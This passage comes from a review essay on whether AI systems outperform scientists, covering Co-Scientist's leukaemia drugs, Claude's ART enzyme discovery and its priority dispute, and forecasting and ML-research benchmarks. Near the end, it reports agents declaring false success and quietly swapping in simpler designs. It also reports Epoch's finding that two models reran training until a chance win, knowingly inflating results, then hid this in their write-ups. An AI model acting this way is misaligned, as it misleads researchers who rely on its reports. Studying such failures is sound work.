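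One of them, binimetinib, was very potent, killing cells in a dish at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar (nM). But in an earlier clinical trial, it had done little for patients whose leukaemia had come back or resisted treatment.

For a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again chose three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The researchers measured the amount of KIRA6 needed to inhibit each type of cell by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

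| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nM) | Compared with the control cells |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times less |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times less |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 | |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 4.8 times more |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 9.7 times more |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference, which is promising for leukaemias that resemble KG-1a. But in two of the four leukaemia lines, a dose large enough to work would have harmed the control cells more than the leukaemia cells.

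The idea was also only partly new. KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, and according to Co-Scientist's own review, other researchers had already explored targeting that protein in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist rated its suggestion's novelty as moderate.

The other two drugs had little effect on MOLM-13 cells, though KIRA6 was also least effective in those cells. Across both rounds, four of the eight drugs failed. Of the seven drug combinations Co-Scientist also proposed, only two were synergistic in both leukaemia lines tested, meaning the drugs had a greater effect together than their separate effects would predict. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three of its proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. These are respectable results. Gottweis and colleagues report the failures, although they write in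 one caption that experiments verified all the hypotheses.

### Claude and the repeating DNA

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started a biology research group in spring 2026 and announced the group's first result on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

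The search was for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend against phages. The gene for such an enzyme often sits next to other DNA that works with it, so unusual neighbouring DNA can point to an undiscovered system.

Biologists usually search large DNA databases with programs that sort sequences by features chosen in advance. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that these programs miss anything unusual outside those features. A human expert might notice it, but no expert can read billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could read sequences and notice what such programs miss.

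*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Anthropic's scientists gave the search to agents running the Claude Mythos 5 model in a single brief. One agent did each task and another reviewed it, and the agents could open further tasks. They ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They found about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

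The announced result came from a side investigation, which began when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Yoon and colleagues traced the observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Ordinary software can also detect repeats, but someone has to decide to run it on that stretch of DNA.

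The agents had found a family that Anthropic calls array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in phages and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and a row of evenly spaced repeats in units of about 200 DNA letters. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so only the repeats and the partner gene were new. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the DNA between the repeats provides short RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its target. ART lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

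Anthropic's scientists, who did all the laboratory work, found that the row of repeats produces distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A phage probably wouldn't make so much of them if they had no use. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART does.

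### Who found it first, and what was found

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. His team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre says his unpublished doctoral work describes "essentially the same finding". He had also used Claude extensively for that work and kept drafts and analyses in a private account.

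*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, which the company denies. According to Recul, Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Outsiders can't yet compare his evidence with Anthropic's.

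Whether Claude had any access to Mestre's work matters more for credit than for deciding whether Claude went beyond the experts. If Mestre's account is right, an expert had already found the pattern, and Claude at best found it independently. Co-Scientist's answer about cf-PICIs also matched an unpublished human finding. That match counted as a success and Claude's as an embarrassment, mainly because Google's researchers knew about the human finding beforehand, while Anthropic had announced Claude's result as new. Such matches are good evidence that a system can equal experts, but they can't show that it surpasses them.

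Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (O'Donnell, 2026, MIT Technology Review) quotes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what it does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them, and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

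The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Researchers in Japan reported its unusual repeats in 1987, but nobody showed experimentally that they help bacteria resist phages until 2007. The first observation was valuable, but most of the scientific work came later. A function also gives a laboratory something definite to test. If a language model designs a protein to bind to a chosen target, an experiment can show whether it binds, whereas ART came with no such testable prediction.

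### What would show that a result is beyond experts

A convincing result would have to be absent from the public record. This is hard to establish because parts of an answer may have been published even when the full answer has not, as with cf-PICIs. A literature search by the system itself is weak evidence that a result is new. Co-Scientist, for example, relies on open-access papers, so it may miss earlier work behind a paywall.

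To outperform specialists, a system must also find an answer that they looked for and missed, since many results are new only because nobody tried to find them. Any answer can seem obvious in hindsight, so researchers should give specialists the same question and papers before revealing the system's answer, and count how many propose it. Google's researchers came close to this when they collected experts' best guesses, but they had Gemini compare the guesses instead of testing them in a laboratory.

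The result must be right, and someone must state the exact claim beforehand. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that a hypothesis specific enough to test can be mistaken for a broader discovery. The evidence for ART supports the claim that the repeats exist and produce RNA, but not the suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the system could turn out to be a new way to edit genes.

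Finally, researchers need to report how many proposals failed. If each proposal has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one in five of the drugs a leukaemia specialist might pick inhibited some leukaemia cells, three picks would include at least one success 49% of the time. One success in three would therefore be unremarkable. If nineteen reports each had only a 5% chance of success, there would be at least one success 62% of the time. The actual chances are unknown, so a comparison is necessary. Google could have mixed Co-Scientist's three new drugs with three chosen by specialists and three drawn at random, and asked a laboratory to test all nine without knowing their source.

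None of the three main results meets all four conditions.

| Result | Absent from the record | Missed by specialists who looked | Right | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How cf-PICIs spread | The full answer was, but its main parts were not | No | Yes | One question with a known answer |
| KIRA6 for leukaemia | The drug was, but its target was not | Nobody tested this | Strong effect in one of four leukaemia lines | Two of three new drugs |
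| ART | The repeats and partner gene apparently were | No, if Mestre is right | The pattern exists, but its function is unknown | One result announced from 19 reports |

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) accepts that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but describes the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

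### Four autonomous research attempts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) gives a fuller account of failures. Trehan and Chopra tried to have language models turn a research idea into a finished paper with little human help. They chose machine learning because a computer can run all the experiments. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers, and planned and evaluated the experiments. Claude Code, a programming agent, wrote and ran the software.

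The researchers started from more than 135 papers and narrowed the ideas to four after asking the original papers' authors about their quality and feasibility. Three of the four ideas then failed.

| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Getting AI agents to cooperate without practising together | Failed while running the experiments | Drifted from the plan, fell back on familiar methods |
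| Planning ahead in a simulated world that includes chance | Failed at evaluation | Drifted from the plan, poor experimental design |
| Changing how a model learns to simulate a world | Failed at evaluation | Drifted from the plan, fell back on familiar methods |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety training | Published | Fell back on familiar methods, lost track of earlier work |

Drift usually began with a practical obstacle. The second project was meant to combine two existing methods in a new way, but training was so slow that it hit time limits after only 1% of its steps. The programming agent replaced the design with a simpler standard one, which it described as more efficient. The new program could run but no longer tested the idea.

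The one successful paper reported that a plausible method for detecting such attempts does not work well. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The human reviewer considered the paper sound but limited and gave it a borderline acceptance. It does not show that the system was better than a good researcher.

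The agents also tended to declare success despite obvious failures. People ended most of the failed experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. A laboratory that relied on such agents to count their own failures would probably undercount them.

These four attempts can't establish a general failure rate. They also used models that Anthropic and Google have since replaced, and newer agents may be much better at staying with a difficult plan. Another weakness comes from gaps in the published record. Trehan and Chopra cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found that GPT-5 Pro was often too confident in existing methods. Sawhney and Sellke were not surprised, because mathematical papers rarely explain why a more obvious approach fails. Gottweis and colleagues likewise list Co-Scientist's lack of access to negative experimental results as one of its limitations.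 A specialist may know from years of failed experiments that an attractive idea won't work, even if nobody has published those failures.

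## Predicting the results of experiments before they are run

When a laboratory confirms a language model's hypothesis, researchers usually don't know whether a specialist would have proposed it too. Forecasting makes models and experts easier to compare. Researchers describe an experiment's design to a model and to human experts, ask both to predict the result, and compare their answers with what happened. The scoring therefore doesn't depend on an expert's opinion, and wrong forecasts count as much as right ones. A model can't have memorised a result that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, although its training data may include an early draft that revealed part of it.

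Predicting an experiment's result is much like Yudkowsky's example of predicting a paper's results section. This test has weaknesses. Journals prefer striking results, so a forecaster who always expects a treatment to work scores better than it deserves. Published results are also sometimes wrong, though people can partly foresee which ones. Jones (2026), a journalist who covered a large replication project for Nature, reports that people predicted whether papers would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy at best. Computers failed badly at this in that project, but newer AI systems do far better.

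Three large tests compared models' predictions with people's, one in neuroscience, one in social science, and one in a mixture of physics, chemistry and biology. Models clearly beat experts in the first and roughly equalled pooled human forecasts in the second. Both models and experts did badly in the third. Researchers have also tested predictions of machine-learning experiments, as in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

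### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. For each of 200 abstracts published in the Journal of Neuroscience in 2023, neuroscientists wrote a second version with different results but the same background and methods. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" throughout so that the abstract still made sense. The task is to pick the original, so guessing scores 50%.

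The neuroscientists who took the test read both versions and chose one. The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which measures how improbable a model rates a piece of text. For a text X of t tokens, it is

PPL(X) = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a three-token text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. If an edit replaces the last token with one that has a probability of 1/64, the perplexity rises to 8. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

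| Test-taker | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 171 neuroscientists | 63.4% |
| Only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise | 66.2% |
| 15 language models, on average | 81.4% |

Every model beat the neuroscientists' average. Models with 7 billion weights scored about the same as much larger ones, and versions trained for conversation did worse than the pretrained models they came from. Luo and colleagues then trained one of the 7-billion-weight models further on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which raised its score by three points. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* puts the resulting accuracy at 86%.

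The models might have seen the abstracts in training. To test for memorisation, the researchers compared each abstract's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but has very low perplexity has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. This mainly rules out word-for-word memorisation. It doesn't show whether a paper was in the training data, because scientific articles known to be in some models' training data gave similar results to articles known to be absent.

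Two other, more useful checks show that leakage into the training data can't explain the main result. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, whereas leaked early drafts would have helped them more on the earlier ones. The researchers also trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts.

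The models and the neuroscientists had trouble with different questions. Across the 200 abstracts, the correlation between what was difficult for an average model and what was difficult for the experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. This is promising for teams of people and machines, because each could correct the other's mistakes. It also suggests that the models relied on different clues from the experts.

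### Is choosing the real abstract a forecast?

A scientist planning an experiment isn't given two possible results, one of which is guaranteed to be right. Luo and colleagues present this two-way choice as a step towards systems that list possible results and judge how likely each one is.

A more serious objection is that the people who wrote the abstracts already knew the results. They chose which background to mention and how to frame the question, and those choices may hint at what they found. An altered result may then fit the rest of the abstract slightly less well, so a model could pick the real one without knowing much about the brain. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they weren't just spotting clumsy editing. But that experiment can't separate the information in the methods from the hints in the framing. A stricter test would use descriptions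 of experiments written before anyone had the data.

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small models of an old design, GPT-2, on 20 years of neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, so that "brain" became "niarb". On reversed BrainBench abstracts, these models did at least as well as models trained on normal text. The smallest, with 124 million weights, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. The difficulty of questions for people correlated only weakly with their difficulty for the normal models (0.13), and even more weakly with their difficulty for the reversed ones (0.05).

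The finding is less damaging than it sounds, even though a model that reads backwards processes the conclusion before the methods, and scientists don't make predictions that way. The probability of a whole text is the same whether one multiplies the probabilities from the beginning or from the end. If a result makes the methods more probable, the methods also make that result more probable. Reading direction therefore shouldn't matter much to a model that has learned which methods and results go together. The three researchers conclude that such models are general pattern learners, and that their success is not evidence that they process language as people do.

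So BrainBench shows that models have learned better than individual neuroscientists which findings fit which studies. It doesn't show that they can reason about an experiment. Even small models succeed at the test, which suggests that it doesn't require much reasoning.

### Forecasting survey experiments

In social science, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published a larger test in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment by recording their plans beforehand, which makes disappointing results harder to hide.

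In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and then everyone answers the same question. Ashokkumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate the participants. They gave it a description of an imaginary American, showed it the material from one version of the experiment and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary people and took the difference in average answers between versions as GPT-4's forecast of the effect.

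The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier analysis of 70 experiments. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization doesn't explain it.

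However, the forecasts exaggerated the effects, by about a factor of two according to a commentary on the study by the economist Steve Bickley. The high correlation does not capture this error. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is perfect, but the errors are 1, 2 and 4 points, so by squared error, which Cunningham's definitions use, the model does no better than a forecast of no effect for every message. Halving its forecasts would fix this if the exaggeration is consistent across studies. The problem doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know which message works best. Bickley also notes that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

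The study also covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions together. Correlations were lower for these effects, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. The correlations may be lower because the teams behind a megastudy all submit interventions they expect to work, so the effects differ little and are hard to rank.

Forecasting an effect is easier in one respect than forecasting opinion itself. Suppose 55% of people support a policy without a message and 57% with it, but a simulation predicts 70% and 74%. The simulation overestimates support by at least 15 points but the effect by only two, because most of the error cancels in the subtraction. This may be why GPT-4 could predict experimental effects well even though simulated respondents replicate real surveys poorly. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*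 (Smith, 2026) found that they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

Other studies had similar results. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 119 experts on one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's pooled forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Models have more trouble with interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participants, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The review also cites about 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which take place in ordinary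 life rather than in a survey.

Training on measured behaviour can also improve predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, and the models' predictions improved even for studies that were not in the training data. These responses are closer to Brahe's measurements than to psychologists' expert judgement, since they record what participants did.

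### Physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from natural-science papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. Half of its 405 questions are in biology, a quarter in physics and a quarter in chemistry. Each question describes what the scientists set up and measured, then asks for the outcome. One, for example, involves an apparatus that uses lasers to cool a beam of rubidium atoms. Experts spent 7,380 hours writing and checking the questions, or about 18 hours per question.

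About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 32% ask for a description, which a language model grades against a list of points written by an expert. The remaining 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range experts consider acceptable. The researchers turned off web search so the models couldn't look up the papers.

Human experts got about 20% right. Scale Labs' *SciPredict* leaderboard lists the 15 models tested:

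| Developer | Models and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro 25.3%, Gemini 3 Flash 22.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 23.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 22.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 22.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 20.6%, o3-mini 19.8%, o3 17.9%, o4-mini 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 19.2% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B 18.2%, Llama 3.1 8B 14.7% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 32B 17.0%, Qwen3 235B 16.6% |

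The best model scored about five points higher than the experts, though with only 405 questions the gap could be partly luck. Gemini 3 Pro graded the written answers, including its own. The researchers repeated the grading with GPT-5.2 and found no significant difference in the scores.

All these scores are low, and some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Someone who picked at random on every multiple-choice question and got everything else wrong would score roughly 12% (a little less if some questions have several right options). The weakest model scored barely above that. The human experts scored 8.8% in chemistry, compared with 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics.

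The models scored about three points higher when given background facts that experts had selected from earlier papers. Even facts the models already contained helped. But when the models wrote their own background notes first, most did worse than with no notes. So the models already had much of the relevant knowledge but were bad at selecting the parts that mattered. Collins says that choosing what to consider and what to ignore is one of the skills experts learn from one another rather than from papers.

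These models are about a year old or more. Newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, appear on other Scale Labs leaderboards but not on the one for SciPredict. They would probably do better, because SciPredict scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of difficult academic questions on which models have since improved a great deal. But Humanity's Last Exam scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in SciPredict scores, so they are a poor guide to how much better the newer models would do.

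### Knowing which forecasts to trust

A laboratory can benefit from a forecaster that is usually wrong, as long as the forecaster's confidence shows which forecasts are more likely to be right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, forecasts made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time. BrainBench and SciPredict both check whether accuracy rises with confidence, which is a weaker condition than calibration.

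In SciPredict, the experts and the models rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). The experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their ratings of their own confidence were no more informative.

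This difference could matter more than whether experts or models have the higher average accuracy. Suppose experts rate 20 out of 100 results as very feasible to predict and the rest as impossible. At the accuracies above, they get 16 of the 20 right and 4 of the other 80, for a total of 20. A model that gets 24 right has a higher score, even if its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. But a laboratory that acts only on the 20 most trusted forecasts will get 16 correct ones from the experts and about 5 from that model.

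The models were more accurate on outcomes that experts had rated more feasible to predict. So some outcomes are easier to predict, for models as well as people, but the models couldn't identify which ones. A laboratory could have an expert choose the predictable questions and a model answer them.

On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts, whereas SciPredict used the models' written ratings of themselves, partly because companies often don't reveal the underlying probabilities. Those probabilities may carry information about a model's reliability that its written ratings leave out. But the two tests also use very different questions, so nobody can yet say how much of the contrast comes from how they measured confidence.

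### Why the results differ

| | BrainBench | Survey experiments | SciPredict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the real abstract out of two | Forecast the size of each effect | Pick an option, describe the outcome or give a number |
| Score from guessing | 50% | Correlation of 0 | About 12% |
| Human comparison | Individual neuroscientists | Pooled forecasts | Individual scientists |
| Result | Models well ahead | About equal | Both poor, with the best models slightly ahead |

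The format of the questions explains only part of the disagreement. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers, accuracy fell for nearly every family of models. But SciPredict was also much harder than BrainBench for both experts and models, even after a rough correction for guessing. On BrainBench, the neuroscientists covered 27% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and the models covered 63%. On SciPredict, the experts covered about 9% and the best model about 15%.

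Some fields are also more regular than others. Neuroscientists often study the same brain regions with the same methods, so a model can learn from thousands of papers what usually happens. Survey experiments measure how ordinary people react to text, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people has plenty of relevant material. A SciPredict question, by contrast, may require predicting a measurement from an apparatus that nobody had built before. The exact number can depend on details that the description leaves out and that a model could not learn from reading.

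SciPredict may not have compared AI with the right experts. The percentages that Sehwag and colleagues give for the group's degrees and fields fit a total of 39 people, who had to cover 33 specialities. About three quarters had doctorates. The researchers say they matched questions to each person's area of active research, but they list zoology among the fields of those who answered questions on quantum and atomic physics. Beating this group is weaker evidence that AI can outperform the best experts than beating the people who would run the experiment. This is less of a problem for BrainBench, because all its experts were neuroscientists and the answers for which they rated their expertise highest were only slightly better than the rest.

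Pooling forecasts also matters because it reduces noise. For this reason, *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* compares AI with both individual people and the median forecast of each group. GPT-4 matched pooled forecasts of the survey experiments, which is harder than matching the average person. GPT-4's forecasts also improved when they were averaged over many simulated participants. According to Bickley, the combined human and GPT-4 forecasts were more accurate than either alone, so each contained information that the other lacked.

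Luo and colleagues found that models beat individual neuroscientists on BrainBench, but they didn't compare the models with a panel's vote. If 11 neuroscientists each had a 63.4% chance of picking the right abstract, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right 82% of the time, slightly better than the average model. A real panel would gain less from voting, because experts share training and find some of the same questions hard. The study therefore leaves open how much of the models' lead would remain against neuroscientists working together.

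## Choosing and inventing experiments in machine learning

In machine learning an experiment is usually a computer program, so an AI system can run one without waiting for a laboratory. Besides testing how well a model forecasts results, researchers can therefore test how well it chooses each experiment based on earlier results, and whether it can invent a method that nobody has described. So far, models have been much better at choosing experiments than at inventing methods.

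### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing methods from a conference paper had done better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included a method newer than its knowledge cutoff.

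Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which the researchers describe as no better than random guessing. But each model answered twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. Someone who flipped a coin each time would score only 25%, so GPT-4.1 may have done slightly better than guessing.

For a human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs on language-processing topics. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each on it. The trained system got 29 pairs right (64.4%), while the majority vote of the five researchers got 22 (48.9%), no better than chance. The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, would have got 27 (60%), two fewer than the system.

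The 77% on the full set is firmer evidence that the model learned something. It was about as accurate when the older idea had won, so it did not succeed just by picking the newer one, which usually wins in the paper that introduces it. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects. The improvement came from training only on which idea won. Training on the model's own written reasoning as well left it at about 48%. Measurements rather than expert opinions determined the winners, so the system was not imitating the researchers it beat.

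*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* tested how well models predict the size of a change in score, which they don't need to know to pick a winner. Three models proposed changes to working programs for eight old data-science competitions, such as predicting New York taxi fares. Half the changes were meant to help and half to be plausible but harmful. Five models then predicted the new score for each of 269 changes. In this table, one unit is the standard deviation of the actual score changes on a task, and R² is 1 if predictions and results line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

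| Model | R² | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Every model underestimated large changes. When a score rose by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of about 1.2 on average. Any forecaster with incomplete information will do this, so it doesn't necessarily mean the models were too cautious. Someone who knows nothing about the ideas should predict no change for all of them, and will underestimate every large change. The last column, which is R² divided by the column before it, is more useful because a researcher sees the prediction before the result. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain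 of 1 unit, the actual gain averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large.

Nobody asked human experts to predict the same results, so it's unclear whether an R² of 0.49 is better than an expert would achieve. Each idea also ran only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be chance. Predictions this good would still help researchers decide which ideas to run. If the changes follow a bell curve, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would deliver on average √0.49, or about 70%, of the gain from the best idea.

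### Choosing what to test

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose a whole series of experiments. Its eight tasks involve text or images and include selecting training data, adapting existing models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions can't leak into training data, but they published one task they had decided not to use. That task gives the researcher about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The researcher must select 500 million of them so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text in all nine languages as well as possible.

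The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the result. The model then chooses the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of processor time. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the tested models' programming ability have little effect on the scores.

The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

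compute multiplier = expert's processor hours to reach a score / model's processor hours to reach it.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but the average is nearly the same when everyone is compared on the other seven. Each of its runs cost about $280, while an expert's run cost about $9,100, including pay.

The exact multiplier depends on an awkward rule for comparing runs that end with different scores. The weaker run counts as having taken all 40 hours to reach its final score, and the stronger run counts only up to the moment it first reached that score. Suppose an expert and a model reach the same score at hour 10, the expert never improves on it, and the model later does slightly better. The model's multiplier is then 40/10 = 4, despite its tiny lead. The rule exaggerates an expert's lead in the same way, so it doesn't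 favour either side, but it makes small differences in quality look like large differences in efficiency. The compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, while final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months.

This comparison uses the best human attempt on each task, so it is a version of the super-strong standard that measures processor time instead of error. Opus 5.5 meets that standard on average, though not necessarily on every task. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage in one respect, because it sets the average of the model's runs against the best human run. But with 24 experts over eight tasks, there were only about three per task, and the best of three qualified people may be well short of the best in the field.

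Opus 5.5 won without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. Some used a known recipe with adjusted settings, some combined known components, and some changed a component's structure. None contained a component absent from the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a component's structure.

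The strongest experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation. They began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models also benefited from a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and experts might also have done worse without knowing the scoring method.

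Models do less well when experts' preferences define good judgement. *TASTE*, a test from Anthropic, uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the right answer in each pair is the one experienced researchers preferred. Models did worse than human researchers. But the researchers had discussed and adjusted their judgements, which the models could not do, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposals would have succeeded.

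### Inventing a method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could invent a training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI withheld a recent discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

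Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. At similar running times it achieved 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 claimed a gain in its write-up, but its method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

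The results of newer models are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, after searching the starting code for that name. If a model remembers the paper, the test measures its ability to reproduce a method rather than invent one.

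These contaminated runs still showed that knowing the answer wasn't enough. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when the researchers gave it the paper. So a model that fails this test may have lacked a good idea or failed to make one work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on questions from two papers that were not yet public, so it could not have learned the answers from those papers in training. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional processor time to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

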